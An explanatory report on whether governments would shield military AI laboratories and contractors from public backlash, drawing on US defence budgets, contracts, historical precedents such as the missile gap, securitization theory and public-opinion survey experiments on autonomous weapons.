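# Would governments protect AI weapons laboratories from public backlash?

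## AI weapons laboratories, public backlash and state protection

An AI weapons laboratory is any organisation that develops artificial intelligence for weapons, targeting or military command. Some are government laboratories and some are defence companies, and since 2025 several makers of general-purpose chatbots have also held military contracts. These laboratories develop autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. They also develop a good deal of software that searches drone footage, suggests targets or carries data between units and their commanders.

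One prediction is that if public opposition to AI weapons keeps growing, national governments will keep the laboratories developing them funded, lawful and working, because they value the military capability more than they fear the opposition. This matters because some people who worry about AI count on public anger to slow its development, and military work is the part most likely to escape that pressure. Public anger might then restrain work on chatbots and medical software but not on targeting systems.

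### Three kinds of laboratory

Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US laboratories that look after the nuclear arsenal, is an example of a government AI weapons laboratory. Its researchers are building AI tools for threat detection and decision support in nuclear command and control, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Sandia has no consumers to lose, but it depends on the public through the federal budget. Congress gave the Department of Energy, the laboratories' parent department, $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models at its laboratories with industry partners, and a later Congress can decline to renew the funding.

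Anduril is a defence company that makes autonomous weapons and the software that connects them. In October 2026 it announced an Army contract to extend a new command system to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). The contract's base period is worth $162.8 million, about 9 per cent of the $1.8 billion maximum, and Anduril had to beat Lockheed Martin to the work after the two companies had built rival systems for nearly a year. Because a company in this position depends on contracts, an angry public can affect it mainly through Congress and the Pentagon. Some of its peers have more secure funding. Palantir's targeting software is now a "program of record", which brings long-term funding, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026). The same investigation found that nine AI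 firms with defence business had increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade, which is roughly what one would expect of firms whose biggest customer answers to Congress.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a general AI company with military contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) details these contracts, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that a news outlet obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". A February 2026 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military, including in the commands that run operations. OpenAI would probably reject the label of weapons laboratory, and its spokesperson says that its agreement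 forbids the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the definition of a weapons laboratory also covers targeting and command, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that troops using Palantir's Maven targeting system like the newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

A general AI company is the easiest of these organisations for the public to hurt. Its customers can cancel, its engineers can move to a competitor and its investors can sell, all without any help from a politician. It can also survive without military work. Anduril would have almost no business without it, whereas OpenAI operated under terms of service that prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. Google dropped a comparable ban the following year. Those reversals suggest that a company's promises are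 weak evidence about what it will do, but also that a firm that entered the field within two years could leave it as quickly if staying hurt its business.

### Backlash and the degrees of protection

Backlash here means organised or widespread opposition that harms its target's interests, through votes, protest, boycotts, staff resistance, lawsuits or local refusals to host a site. Disapproval that does no such harm is not backlash, however widespread it is in polls. It lacks salience, the weight an issue carries in what people do, such as how they vote. Protest does not always do such harm either. In March 2026, demonstrators displayed "killer robots" in front of the US Capitol to oppose OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but the contract continued. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) includes a picture of the protest.

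The University of Michigan plans to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory. The township board formally opposed it and residents protested for months, but the university's regents approved $785 million in construction costs in November 2026, by seven votes to one (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). The case is an imperfect example because nobody has called the centre an AI weapons site, although Los Alamos has confirmed that nuclear weapons research will take place there. The university describes it as a centre for high-performance computing in medicine, energy and national security. Much of the anger concerns water, electricity, noise, burial grounds and the lack of consultation, so even fierce resistance to a laboratory may be mainly about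 its location rather than AI weapons.

State protection is government action, or deliberate inaction, that keeps a laboratory's weapons work going despite backlash. In its weakest form, the government only tolerates the work, declining to intervene and telling the public little. Ayoub (2026) warned in *The Business of Military AI* of the dangers of rapid military adoption of AI without oversight. The Brennan Center, the law and policy institute that published the report, found that even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether they work, often stays hidden from Congress and the public. This secrecy protects a programme with little government effort, because people cannot easily organise against a system they have never heard of.

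Funding is a stronger commitment. The Brennan Center estimates that the US Defense Department has allocated at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016, not counting secret ones. The department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons for 2026 alone. These sums leave little doubt that the government wants the work done, but they don't show whether it would keep funding the work if doing so started to lose elections.

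Besides funding the work, a government can exempt it from rules, usually through a carve-out, a clause that frees military or national security uses from a law that binds everyone else. In Ypsilanti the regents relied on an older, general exemption that frees the university from local building and zoning law whatever it builds, so the township's objection had no legal force. The residents may not have lost altogether, though, because exemptions can be withdrawn and the project's funding is unsettled. Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill in June to end the university's power to override local rules when it buys land. According to Giella, the university's president told a member of Congress in a letter that Los Alamos had committed no funds, and a Los Alamos spokesperson said that the classified centre was not currently in the federal nuclear agency's budget plans for later years.

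Defence in court and by the police is a stronger form of protection still. A government can send its lawyers, plead secrecy, or have police clear a blockade. In the United States, it can also extend some of its own legal protection to a supplier through the government contractor defence, which under set conditions frees a company from liability for a design the government approved. Court defence can be routine. When The Intercept sued for the AI contracts, a Justice Department attorney represented the Pentagon, and many of the pages released were heavily redacted.

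The strongest protection a government can offer is to take the work in-house, using its own staff and machines. Boycotts and investor campaigns would then lose their target. This step is harder with AI than it was with the atomic bomb because, as CSIS observes, private firms have driven the most advanced AI, whereas the military heavily developed many earlier strategic technologies. A government that nationalised the weapons work would still want newer models from private firms. Los Alamos itself runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer.

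Programme protection, which keeps weapons work going whoever does it, does not always come with company protection, which keeps a particular firm safe from harm. In 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lost its place in the Pentagon's classified AI programme, but the programme continued. The company had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, which bars or limits the use of its products. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other technology companies for its classified networks, according to the German broadcaster DW. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and all of the Maven work months before that, Michael told a group of reporters that included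 Vincent.

Michael concluded from the episode that relying on one model had been a mistake, and the Pentagon now wants several. The Air Force is also spreading its work among suppliers. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, reported that two companies would build the aircraft while six others competed to write the autonomy software. The more suppliers a government has, the less it needs to shield any one of them. A boycott that drove one company out of military work would hurt that company but might barely slow the work.

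### Miller's essay and the replies to it

The debate about backlash goes back to a 2023 essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Miller was asking whether anyone would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, by 2043. He was not writing about weapons laboratories in particular. He thought forecasters had paid too much attention to technical difficulty and too little to disgust. He expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to each outrage many people. Once they came to see AI research as evil, he argued, the stigma would cut off four things the research needs.

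In Miller's account, the laboratories would lose talent first, because AI researchers are used to high status and have little experience of being hated, and most of them could earn a good living in another branch of computing. Investors would then avoid the stigmatized industry, and large corporations would sell the AI units that were lowering their share price. Next, chip sellers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would stop doing business with the laboratories. Legal permission would go last, because Miller thought that laws against a technology are easy to pass once people already abhor it, as with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. He thought international agreements to stop the research would become much easier if the anger took hold in both the United States and China.

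Miller's essay is a forecast based on moral psychology, and it does not measure how much stigma it takes to close a laboratory. Stigma also works differently when the customer is a defence ministry, because a government can replace investors' money with its own and writes the laws that would have to forbid the work. The laboratory could still lose staff and suppliers, since more funding does not make reluctant engineers enthusiastic. Miller listed arms dealers among the people society already shuns, yet many governments still buy from them.

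In the comments, one reader pointed out to Miller that nuclear bombs still exist, that nuclear scientists are not widely stigmatised, and that AI research is easier to do in private than research that needs controlled materials. Miller replied with examples of fields he believed activists had slowed, such as behaviour genetics and intelligence research. Defence ministries have little demand for behaviour genetics, so it is weak evidence that activists could slow military AI research. Another reader expected the public to blame killer robots or offensive pornography on the firms that made them, not on AI as a whole. If that reader is right, most of the industry faces less danger from a backlash than Miller thought, but weapons laboratories face more.

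A commenter also pointed out that the US military was spending billions on automating warfare even though many AI researchers had pledged not to build lethal autonomous weapons. Miller agreed, and expected military uses of AI to continue, especially in the United States and China. He also expected them to kill civilians, which would add to the backlash. On his account, weapons work could continue even while helping to provoke the anger that stops other AI research.

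### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the case for expecting state protection runs as follows.

1. **Governments value the capability.** Frank Kendall, who spent decades at the Pentagon under both parties, put it to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists this way: "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted." He was talking about adoption, which is easier than holding on to something unpopular.
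2. **They value it more than they fear the opposition.** This is a comparison, and either side of it can move. A rival's new weapon raises the value. A close election raises the fear, and so might a disaster that people blame on AI.
3. **Security reasons persuade enough of the public.** Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. "Enough" need not mean a majority in the polls. It may only mean that few people change their vote.
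4. **Governments have the means to protect.** They need money, exemptions, courts and police that work against the kind of opposition they actually face. Police can reopen a road but cannot stop an engineer from resigning.
5. **Past programmes bear this out.** Nuclear weapons are the obvious case of a programme that outlasted mass protest, but a fair test has to include the weapons that governments gave up.

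Whether a government protects AI weapons laboratories from public backlash depends mostly on whether it values the weapons more than it fears the political consequences. A government that badly wants the weapons and has every legal power it needs may still give way if it expects to lose office over them. Public persuasion matters mainly because it lowers that fear, so a government could do without it where opponents are numerous but vote on other issues. The historical record is the best available check on whether governments with similar motives and powers have held out against backlash. Weapons programmes are safer than individual firms, because a government that fears losing office can often sacrifice one company or site and keep the capability.

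## Why governments want these laboratories to keep working

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software for running many of them together, had a budget of $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to give it $54.6 billion, more than it requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Congress has so far offered only a small part of that money.

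### The request and what Congress did with it

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covers "all unmanned efforts", from procurement to training and maintenance, so part of the increase is probably money that would have gone to other offices in earlier years. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* puts drone and counter-drone spending across the whole department at about $74 billion.

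Most of the group's money also depended on a bill that might not pass. Only $1 billion was in the base budget, which Congress votes on every year (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*). The administration hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, which allows the Senate to pass a budget bill by a simple majority. By June, Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, two senior Republicans who write the Senate's spending bills, doubted that a reconciliation bill would pass (Insinna, 2026, *'Not an option': Top Senate defense appropriator says third reconciliation bill unlikely*). By August, three of the four defence committees had published their own bills, and none included any of the $350 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation ("an initial $350 billion cut"; McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping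 the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*).

Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* a few days later that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for it.

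By then the Senate Appropriations Committee had proposed moving some of the money into the base budget. Its bill, summarised in the committee's *Defense, 2027*, would give the autonomous warfare group an additional $3 billion. That is less than 6 per cent of what the administration had sought through reconciliation, but more than thirteen times the group's 2026 budget.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the military was too slow to buy innovative technologies, and that one-time money gives manufacturers no reason to expand. It did not object to the weapons themselves. Congress's refusal therefore reflects limits on how much it will spend and by which procedure, not a successful backlash. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported in June that the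 Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, would consider cutting expensive conventional systems to protect drone funding if reconciliation failed.

### Fear of a rival

The Senate committee began its case for the money by citing "increasingly aligned adversaries", meaning China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A government that fears a rival may want a weapon it doesn't like because it is afraid of being the one without it. A simple game-theory model shows how this fear can defeat public opposition.

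Suppose two states each choose whether to build AI weapons or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Public backlash, in the form of lost votes, resignations and lawsuits, then takes *c* points from any state that builds.

| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
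| Build | 4 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

If the rival holds back, a state gets 4 − *c* points by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 − *c* by building and 0 by holding back. As long as *c* is below 1, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states build and each gets less than the 3 points it would have had if both had held back. Once *c* rises above 1 in both countries, both hold back.

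A defence minister would probably say that 0 is far too high a score for facing an armed rival without the same weapons. If the score is −3 instead, building is the better reply to a rival that builds as long as *c* is below 4. Suppose *c* is 2 in both countries. If each government expects the other to hold back, holding back scores 3 and building scores 2, so neither has a reason to start. If each expects the other to build, building scores −1 and holding back scores −3, so neither has a reason to stop. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government believes about the other.

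Finally, let *c* be 2 in one state and 0 in the other. The state with no backlash builds whatever its rival does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than −3. The rival expects this, so it builds too and gets −1. Public opposition has made that government worse off without changing its decision. To stop it, the opposition would have to impose a cost above 4, more than four times what would have been enough in the first version of the game. This is the most worrying case for campaigners in a democracy whose main rival tolerates little protest.

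The numbers are invented, so the game shows how the incentives work but not how strong they are. The two states choose only once and without talking, whereas real governments can build a little, watch each other and negotiate, which is one reason talks between Washington and Beijing matter. The game also treats *c* as fixed, although some survey evidence suggests that people object less to autonomous weapons when a rival has them. Finally, it treats each government as a single person weighing the national interest, but much of the support for AI weapons comes from people inside and around a government who have interests of their own.

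### Use in current wars

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a House committee in April 2026 that drones are "so central to the future of warfare" and that the United States was learning from Ukraine and from its own war with Iran (DefenseScoop's *Hegseth*, 2026). According to Ayoub, the military had already used Maven, its AI targeting system, to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, and Anthropic's Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the February strikes on Iran.

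Governments find it harder to give up a system once it has been used in war. Declining to buy a new weapon is an ordinary budget decision, but legislators who vote to take away a tool that commanders already rely on can expect opponents to warn that soldiers will die. The Pentagon now plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times its original budget. But use in war can also give critics evidence, because it produces failures that people can see.

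### Budgets and careers inside the ministry

The autonomous warfare group replaced Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025, according to Defense One (2026), members of Congress were criticising Replicator's slow progress, and it had no permanent home or consistent funding. This probably meant that few officers' careers depended on saving it.

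The Pentagon has since tried to give autonomous weapons a permanent place in its organisation. In April Hegseth promised only a "sub-unified" command, which sits beneath an existing one. On 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command, the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top-level organisations that run American military operations. A four-star general or admiral would lead the new one (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), and each of the armed services would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

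Such a command would create posts, promotions and a staff whose job includes asking for more money. After ten years, many senior officers would have built their careers on autonomous weapons, and Congress would call on them to testify about those weapons. The Pentagon has announced that it wants to launch the command by October 2027, but it needs Congress's approval (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Approval seems likely, since the Senate Armed Services Committee had put a similar command in its own defence bill months earlier (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

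Officers can also have career reasons to oppose the new weapons. If Michael cuts conventional systems to pay for drones, he will make enemies of the officers who fly or command those systems. The Senate committee's decision to spread its drone money across the services may reduce this opposition, because it gives each service a share to defend.

### Jobs, contracts and votes

The older defence companies have long spread the manufacture of big weapons across many congressional districts. Ayoub thinks Anduril may be copying them. The company is based in California but has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Mississippi and Rhode Island are the home states of Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Both locations also have more ordinary explanations, since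 Anduril got its Mississippi site by buying a rocket-motor company and Rhode Island has been a centre of undersea warfare for generations.

Political scientists have studied for decades whether local defence spending changes how legislators vote, and several have found little or no effect. Stephen Cobb (1976) compared defence spending in House districts with members' votes on defence and found no clear relationship. Bruce Ray (1981) also found little evidence of one in a study of "hawkish" voting. James Lindsay (1990) found that members' general policy views explained their votes on strategic nuclear weapons much better than the contracts in their districts did.

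Rebecca Thorpe found a stronger link in *The American Warfare State* (2014) by looking at how much a district depends on defence work. A large contract makes little difference to a big city with many other employers, but it can support much of a rural area's economy. She found that members of Congress from more dependent districts were more likely to support military spending.

None of these studies can easily separate the effect of the money from the tendency of military towns to elect hawks. The null results have another weakness, because committees make most of the bargains before a recorded vote. In 2026, for instance, the Pentagon asked for less money for Army helicopters. McDougal reports that two House committees responded by proposing to raise the Army's aircraft budget by 27 and 47 per cent, while a Senate committee proposed cutting it by 7 per cent. McDougal does not say why. Jobs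 are an obvious possible reason, and in that case concern for jobs helped helicopters rather than drones.

That is roughly what one would expect from Thorpe's finding. By Ayoub's count, Lockheed Martin received $76 billion in defence contracts in 2025, compared with $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir. Hardly any districts depend on a software company with offices in a few rich cities. Drone factories in small towns could change this over time, but for now local jobs probably do more to protect old weapons than to protect AI laboratories.

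### Lobbying and the revolving door

Ayoub found that Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 spending, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed Martin still spent more than both combined. AI investors and executives have also created Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down. They modelled it on a cryptocurrency fund that spent heavily in 2024 to help defeat two Democrats who favoured stricter regulation.

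People also move between the companies and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025, responsible for its business operations and acquisition strategy. The Army also made four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in its reserve, to advise on AI. Obadal has promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances, and the Army says that the four executives will have no role in its contracts. These safeguards may well prevent outright favouritism, but they do nothing about sincere bias, since people who have spent years telling customers that the military needs more AI usually believe it.

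It is hard to measure how much all this achieves. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the side with more money often failed to get its way, largely because existing policy is so hard to change. This difficulty helps AI weapons laboratories, because once a programme has a budget and an office, its lobbyists are defending existing policy and the protesters have to change it.

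### Fear of blame and the missile gap

Voters may never notice money wasted on an unnecessary weapon, but if a leader holds back and then seems to fall behind a rival, the opposition gains an excellent election issue. Defence companies encourage this fear of falling behind. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, and blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy.

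The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a useful test because the supposed Soviet lead did not exist and the United States was in fact ahead. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The following year American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 long-range missiles within about three years of deploying the first ones. John F. Kennedy attacked the Eisenhower administration over the gap and won the presidency in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters that there was no gap. That September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

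The build-up continued anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara conceded in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. A false belief was therefore enough to make the government want the weapons, and it kept building them after the belief was corrected. Kennedy does not seem to have suffered politically for the mistake.

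Dwight Eisenhower resisted some of the demands for a crash programme, which complicates this account. Photographs from spy planes had given him reason to doubt the missile gap, but secrecy prevented him from telling the public his reasons. He could not stand for a third term, which may have made resistance easier. The people putting pressure on the government also wanted more missiles, so the missile gap was not a case of backlash. The episode supports the claim that governments value weapons highly when they fear a rival, but it cannot show that this outweighs their fear of protesters.

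An imaginary gap in AI might be even harder to disprove than one in missiles, because satellite photographs can show missile sites but not the quality of another country's targeting software.

### Britain

Britain has most of the same incentives, though its politics differ. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of national output by 2027 and to pay for it by cutting overseas aid. The development minister resigned over the cut, but Starmer went ahead. After the Strategic Defence Review that June, the government committed more than £4 billion to autonomous systems and set aside a tenth of its equipment budget for new technologies. It also planned a £1 billion "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

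The review drew heavily on the war in Ukraine and the threat from Russia, and ministers have promoted defence spending as a source of jobs. But Parliament hardly ever rewrites the defence budget, so a British MP with a drone factory in the constituency has much less to bargain with than a member of Congress. The decision rests mainly with a few ministers. They can protect a programme more easily than an American president can, but they could also drop it more quickly.

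### What pulls the other way

The clearest electoral danger is a disaster. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed at least 168 people. Early reporting suggested that overreliance on AI might be partly to blame, although the official investigation was still going on in November, and more than 160 members of Congress have demanded answers. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, gives these details in *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026). The group opposes these weapons and has every reason to emphasise a public reaction, yet it concedes that the strike has not slowed the Pentagon down. Legislators can easily demand answers, but the Senate committee's bill, which came out the same month, would increase the money for drones.

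Allies have not had much influence either. The Cipher Brief's article notes that 156 countries, which must include many American allies, supported a United Nations resolution expressing concern about an autonomous arms race. The United States declined to support it, saying it had to keep its lead over China and Russia. Allies could do more by refusing to share data or host equipment, since a United Nations vote only embarrasses Washington.

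Doubts about reliability seem more likely to change what a military buys, because officers have to deal with the consequences. Drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, were difficult to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming, according to Ayoub. Reuters reported in August 2025 that two of the US Navy's drone boats had collided during a test off California, and that the Pentagon had paused a contract with one of the software suppliers. But officers can support adopting AI weapons they do not trust, a paradox that the Army officer Paul Lushenko described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 after surveying colleagues at American war colleges.

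Failure has also tended to hurt the supplier more than the programme. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that would show soldiers AI-generated information about the battlefield. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype. The Army kept the project and reassigned the contract to Anduril.

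## How national security arguments affect public opinion

A government that wants AI weapons needs voters to tolerate them, or at least not to punish it for building them. Its most common argument is that a rival will build them first. Political scientists have a theory of how such arguments work, and since 2013 several have tested the arguments on the public, mostly Americans.

### Securitization

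The best-known account of securitization is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. The book treats calling something a security matter as an act, like making a promise. A speaker declares that something valuable will not survive unless the government takes drastic steps. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures that would normally be unacceptable. Otherwise, the speaker has made only what the book calls a "securitizing move".

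The speaker's standing matters because few people can check national security claims for themselves. Those making such claims about AI weapons include ministers, generals and executives such as Palantir's Shyam Sankar. A general with access to secret intelligence will probably convince more people than an executive whose company sells the proposed solution.

To persuade people, a national security warning has to describe a threat to something they already care about. Few people would campaign to save a weapons company such as Anduril, so defenders of AI weapons laboratories warn instead that the nation or its soldiers will be defenceless against a rival with better weapons, and present the laboratories as the way to prevent this. Buzan and his co-authors thought that a persuasive warning also includes a point of no return and a way out. Here the point of no return is when the rival's lead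 becomes too large to close, and the way out is to fund the laboratories and stop obstructing them.

The audience is whoever can grant or refuse what the speaker wants. It may be Congress when the speaker wants money or a judge when the speaker wants secrecy, but in a boycott or an election it is the public. The exceptional measures might be secrecy, exemption from ordinary law, or a power to make companies cooperate. Buzan and his co-authors required only that a government win enough acceptance to defend using such measures, whether or not it used them.

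By that standard, much of what AI weapons laboratories receive is not exceptional. Congress has treated the request for drone money much like any other budget request.

The main objection to the theory is that it gives no way to predict when an audience will reject a security argument. Buzan and his co-authors define success as acceptance by the audience, so they can describe any outcome, but only afterwards. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that they had paid too little attention to the audience's mood and circumstances.

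Different audiences can also respond differently to the same security argument. In a 2008 study of Britain's decision to invade Iraq, Paul Roe distinguished between the formal support of Parliament and the moral support of the public. Tony Blair won the House of Commons vote by 412 to 149, a month after huge crowds marched through London against the war. A weapons laboratory can probably also operate without public support, as long as legislators keep funding it.

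### Experiments on autonomous weapons

Survey experiments fill part of this gap. A researcher gives randomly chosen groups different arguments and sees which group is more supportive.

In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about completely autonomous weapons, without offering any argument for or against. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, most of them strongly, and 53 per cent supported a campaign to ban them. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. According to the politics site Good Authority, supporters of the weapons hardly ever mentioned humanitarian reasons and instead talked about national self-interest and protecting "our troops".

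Michael Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). When he asked Americans, without further context, whether their country should develop autonomous weapons, 48 per cent disapproved, 38 per cent approved and 15 per cent were unsure. He then ran two experiments. The first varied whether respondents read that the weapons would defend American forces or attack an enemy, and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. People were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. In the second, some respondents read that foreign countries or armed groups were developing such weapons, which significantly increased support for developing them.

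Carpenter thought Horowitz's survey questions were loaded. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she pointed out that he had described possible advantages of the weapons but had never asked respondents to imagine robots that malfunction or slaughter civilians. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works. More people will approve when asked this way, but their answers show when they set their conscience aside, so they don't measure the public conscience that campaigners for a ban had appealed to.

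Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, replied that he had wanted to find out whether favourable information would change people's minds, not to measure conscience, because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons. He strongly suspected that unfavourable information would increase the opposition. He also thought that many respondents knew so little about the subject that they might be expressing "non-attitudes", opinions formed on the spot because somebody asked.

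Carpenter is probably right about conscience, but Horowitz's experiments are closer to what happens in politics, because a government facing a backlash will describe the weapons in the same favourable terms he used. Its opponents will make their own arguments, though, and Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competing arguments can offset each other. An experiment that presents only one side is therefore likely to exaggerate how far opinion would move in a real dispute.

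Horowitz has described the effect more strongly than his data support. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes him as saying that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries already have the technology. But Carpenter noted that 50 per cent of his respondents still opposed the weapons after reading favourable assumptions about them. She did not say which version of the question produced this figure, so it is hard to compare with the 48 per cent who disapproved when given no context.

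*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a larger study, has since confirmed that talk of competitors raises support. It surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. It concluded that security concerns can override opposition to the weapons. But security concerns don't easily explain the result for allies, whose weapons pose little threat. Some respondents may have thought that a weapon is more normal, or more useful, if other countries are building it.

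Competition did not change people's support for international limits on military AI. This suggests that people can want their country to build AI weapons while others do and also want a treaty that stops everyone. They would oppose giving up the weapons unilaterally but might welcome an agreement with Beijing. A government that justifies its laboratories by pointing to a rival could therefore fail to persuade the public to reject arms control.

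The type of enemy may affect public opinion of autonomous weapons less than one would expect. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and what respondents read about the risk that the weapon would hit the wrong target. The type of opponent had no significant effect, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, whereas people in all four countries responded in similar ways to the information about risk. A government would therefore need to persuade people both that the enemy is dangerous and that the weapons work.

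### Six military uses in nine countries

Fully autonomous weapons are only part of what the laboratories make. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries about a wider range of military AI. Respondents rated six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with 4 as the midpoint. The table lists the three non-lethal uses first, then the three lethal ones. The right-hand column is a simple average of the nine national scores.

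| Military use of AI | United States | Britain | Germany | China | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.50 | 5.27 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.47 | 5.15 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.52 | 5.10 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.41 | 5.05 |
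| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.92 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.98 | 4.51 |

The average score falls by only 0.35 points over the first five uses, then by another 0.42 points for the last, in which the AI kills without human intervention. That use scores below the midpoint only in Britain. Identifying targets for air strikes, which is roughly what the Pentagon's Maven system does, scores almost as well as jamming radios. If these answers reflect settled views, most of the work in AI weapons laboratories does not offend the average respondent.

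The same respondents strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. Americans' average agreement was 6.05 out of 7, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that makes such decisions. Many people must have accepted the principle and at least partly accepted an exception to it. The wording probably raised support for the system, because the question described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds more like shooting down missiles than hunting people through a city.

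Jungherr and colleagues then tested which attitudes predicted combined support for all six uses. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, after controlling for the other attitudes and for age, sex and education. Hawkishness, meaning a readiness to accept military force, came second at 0.17 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had no clear link to overall support, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system.

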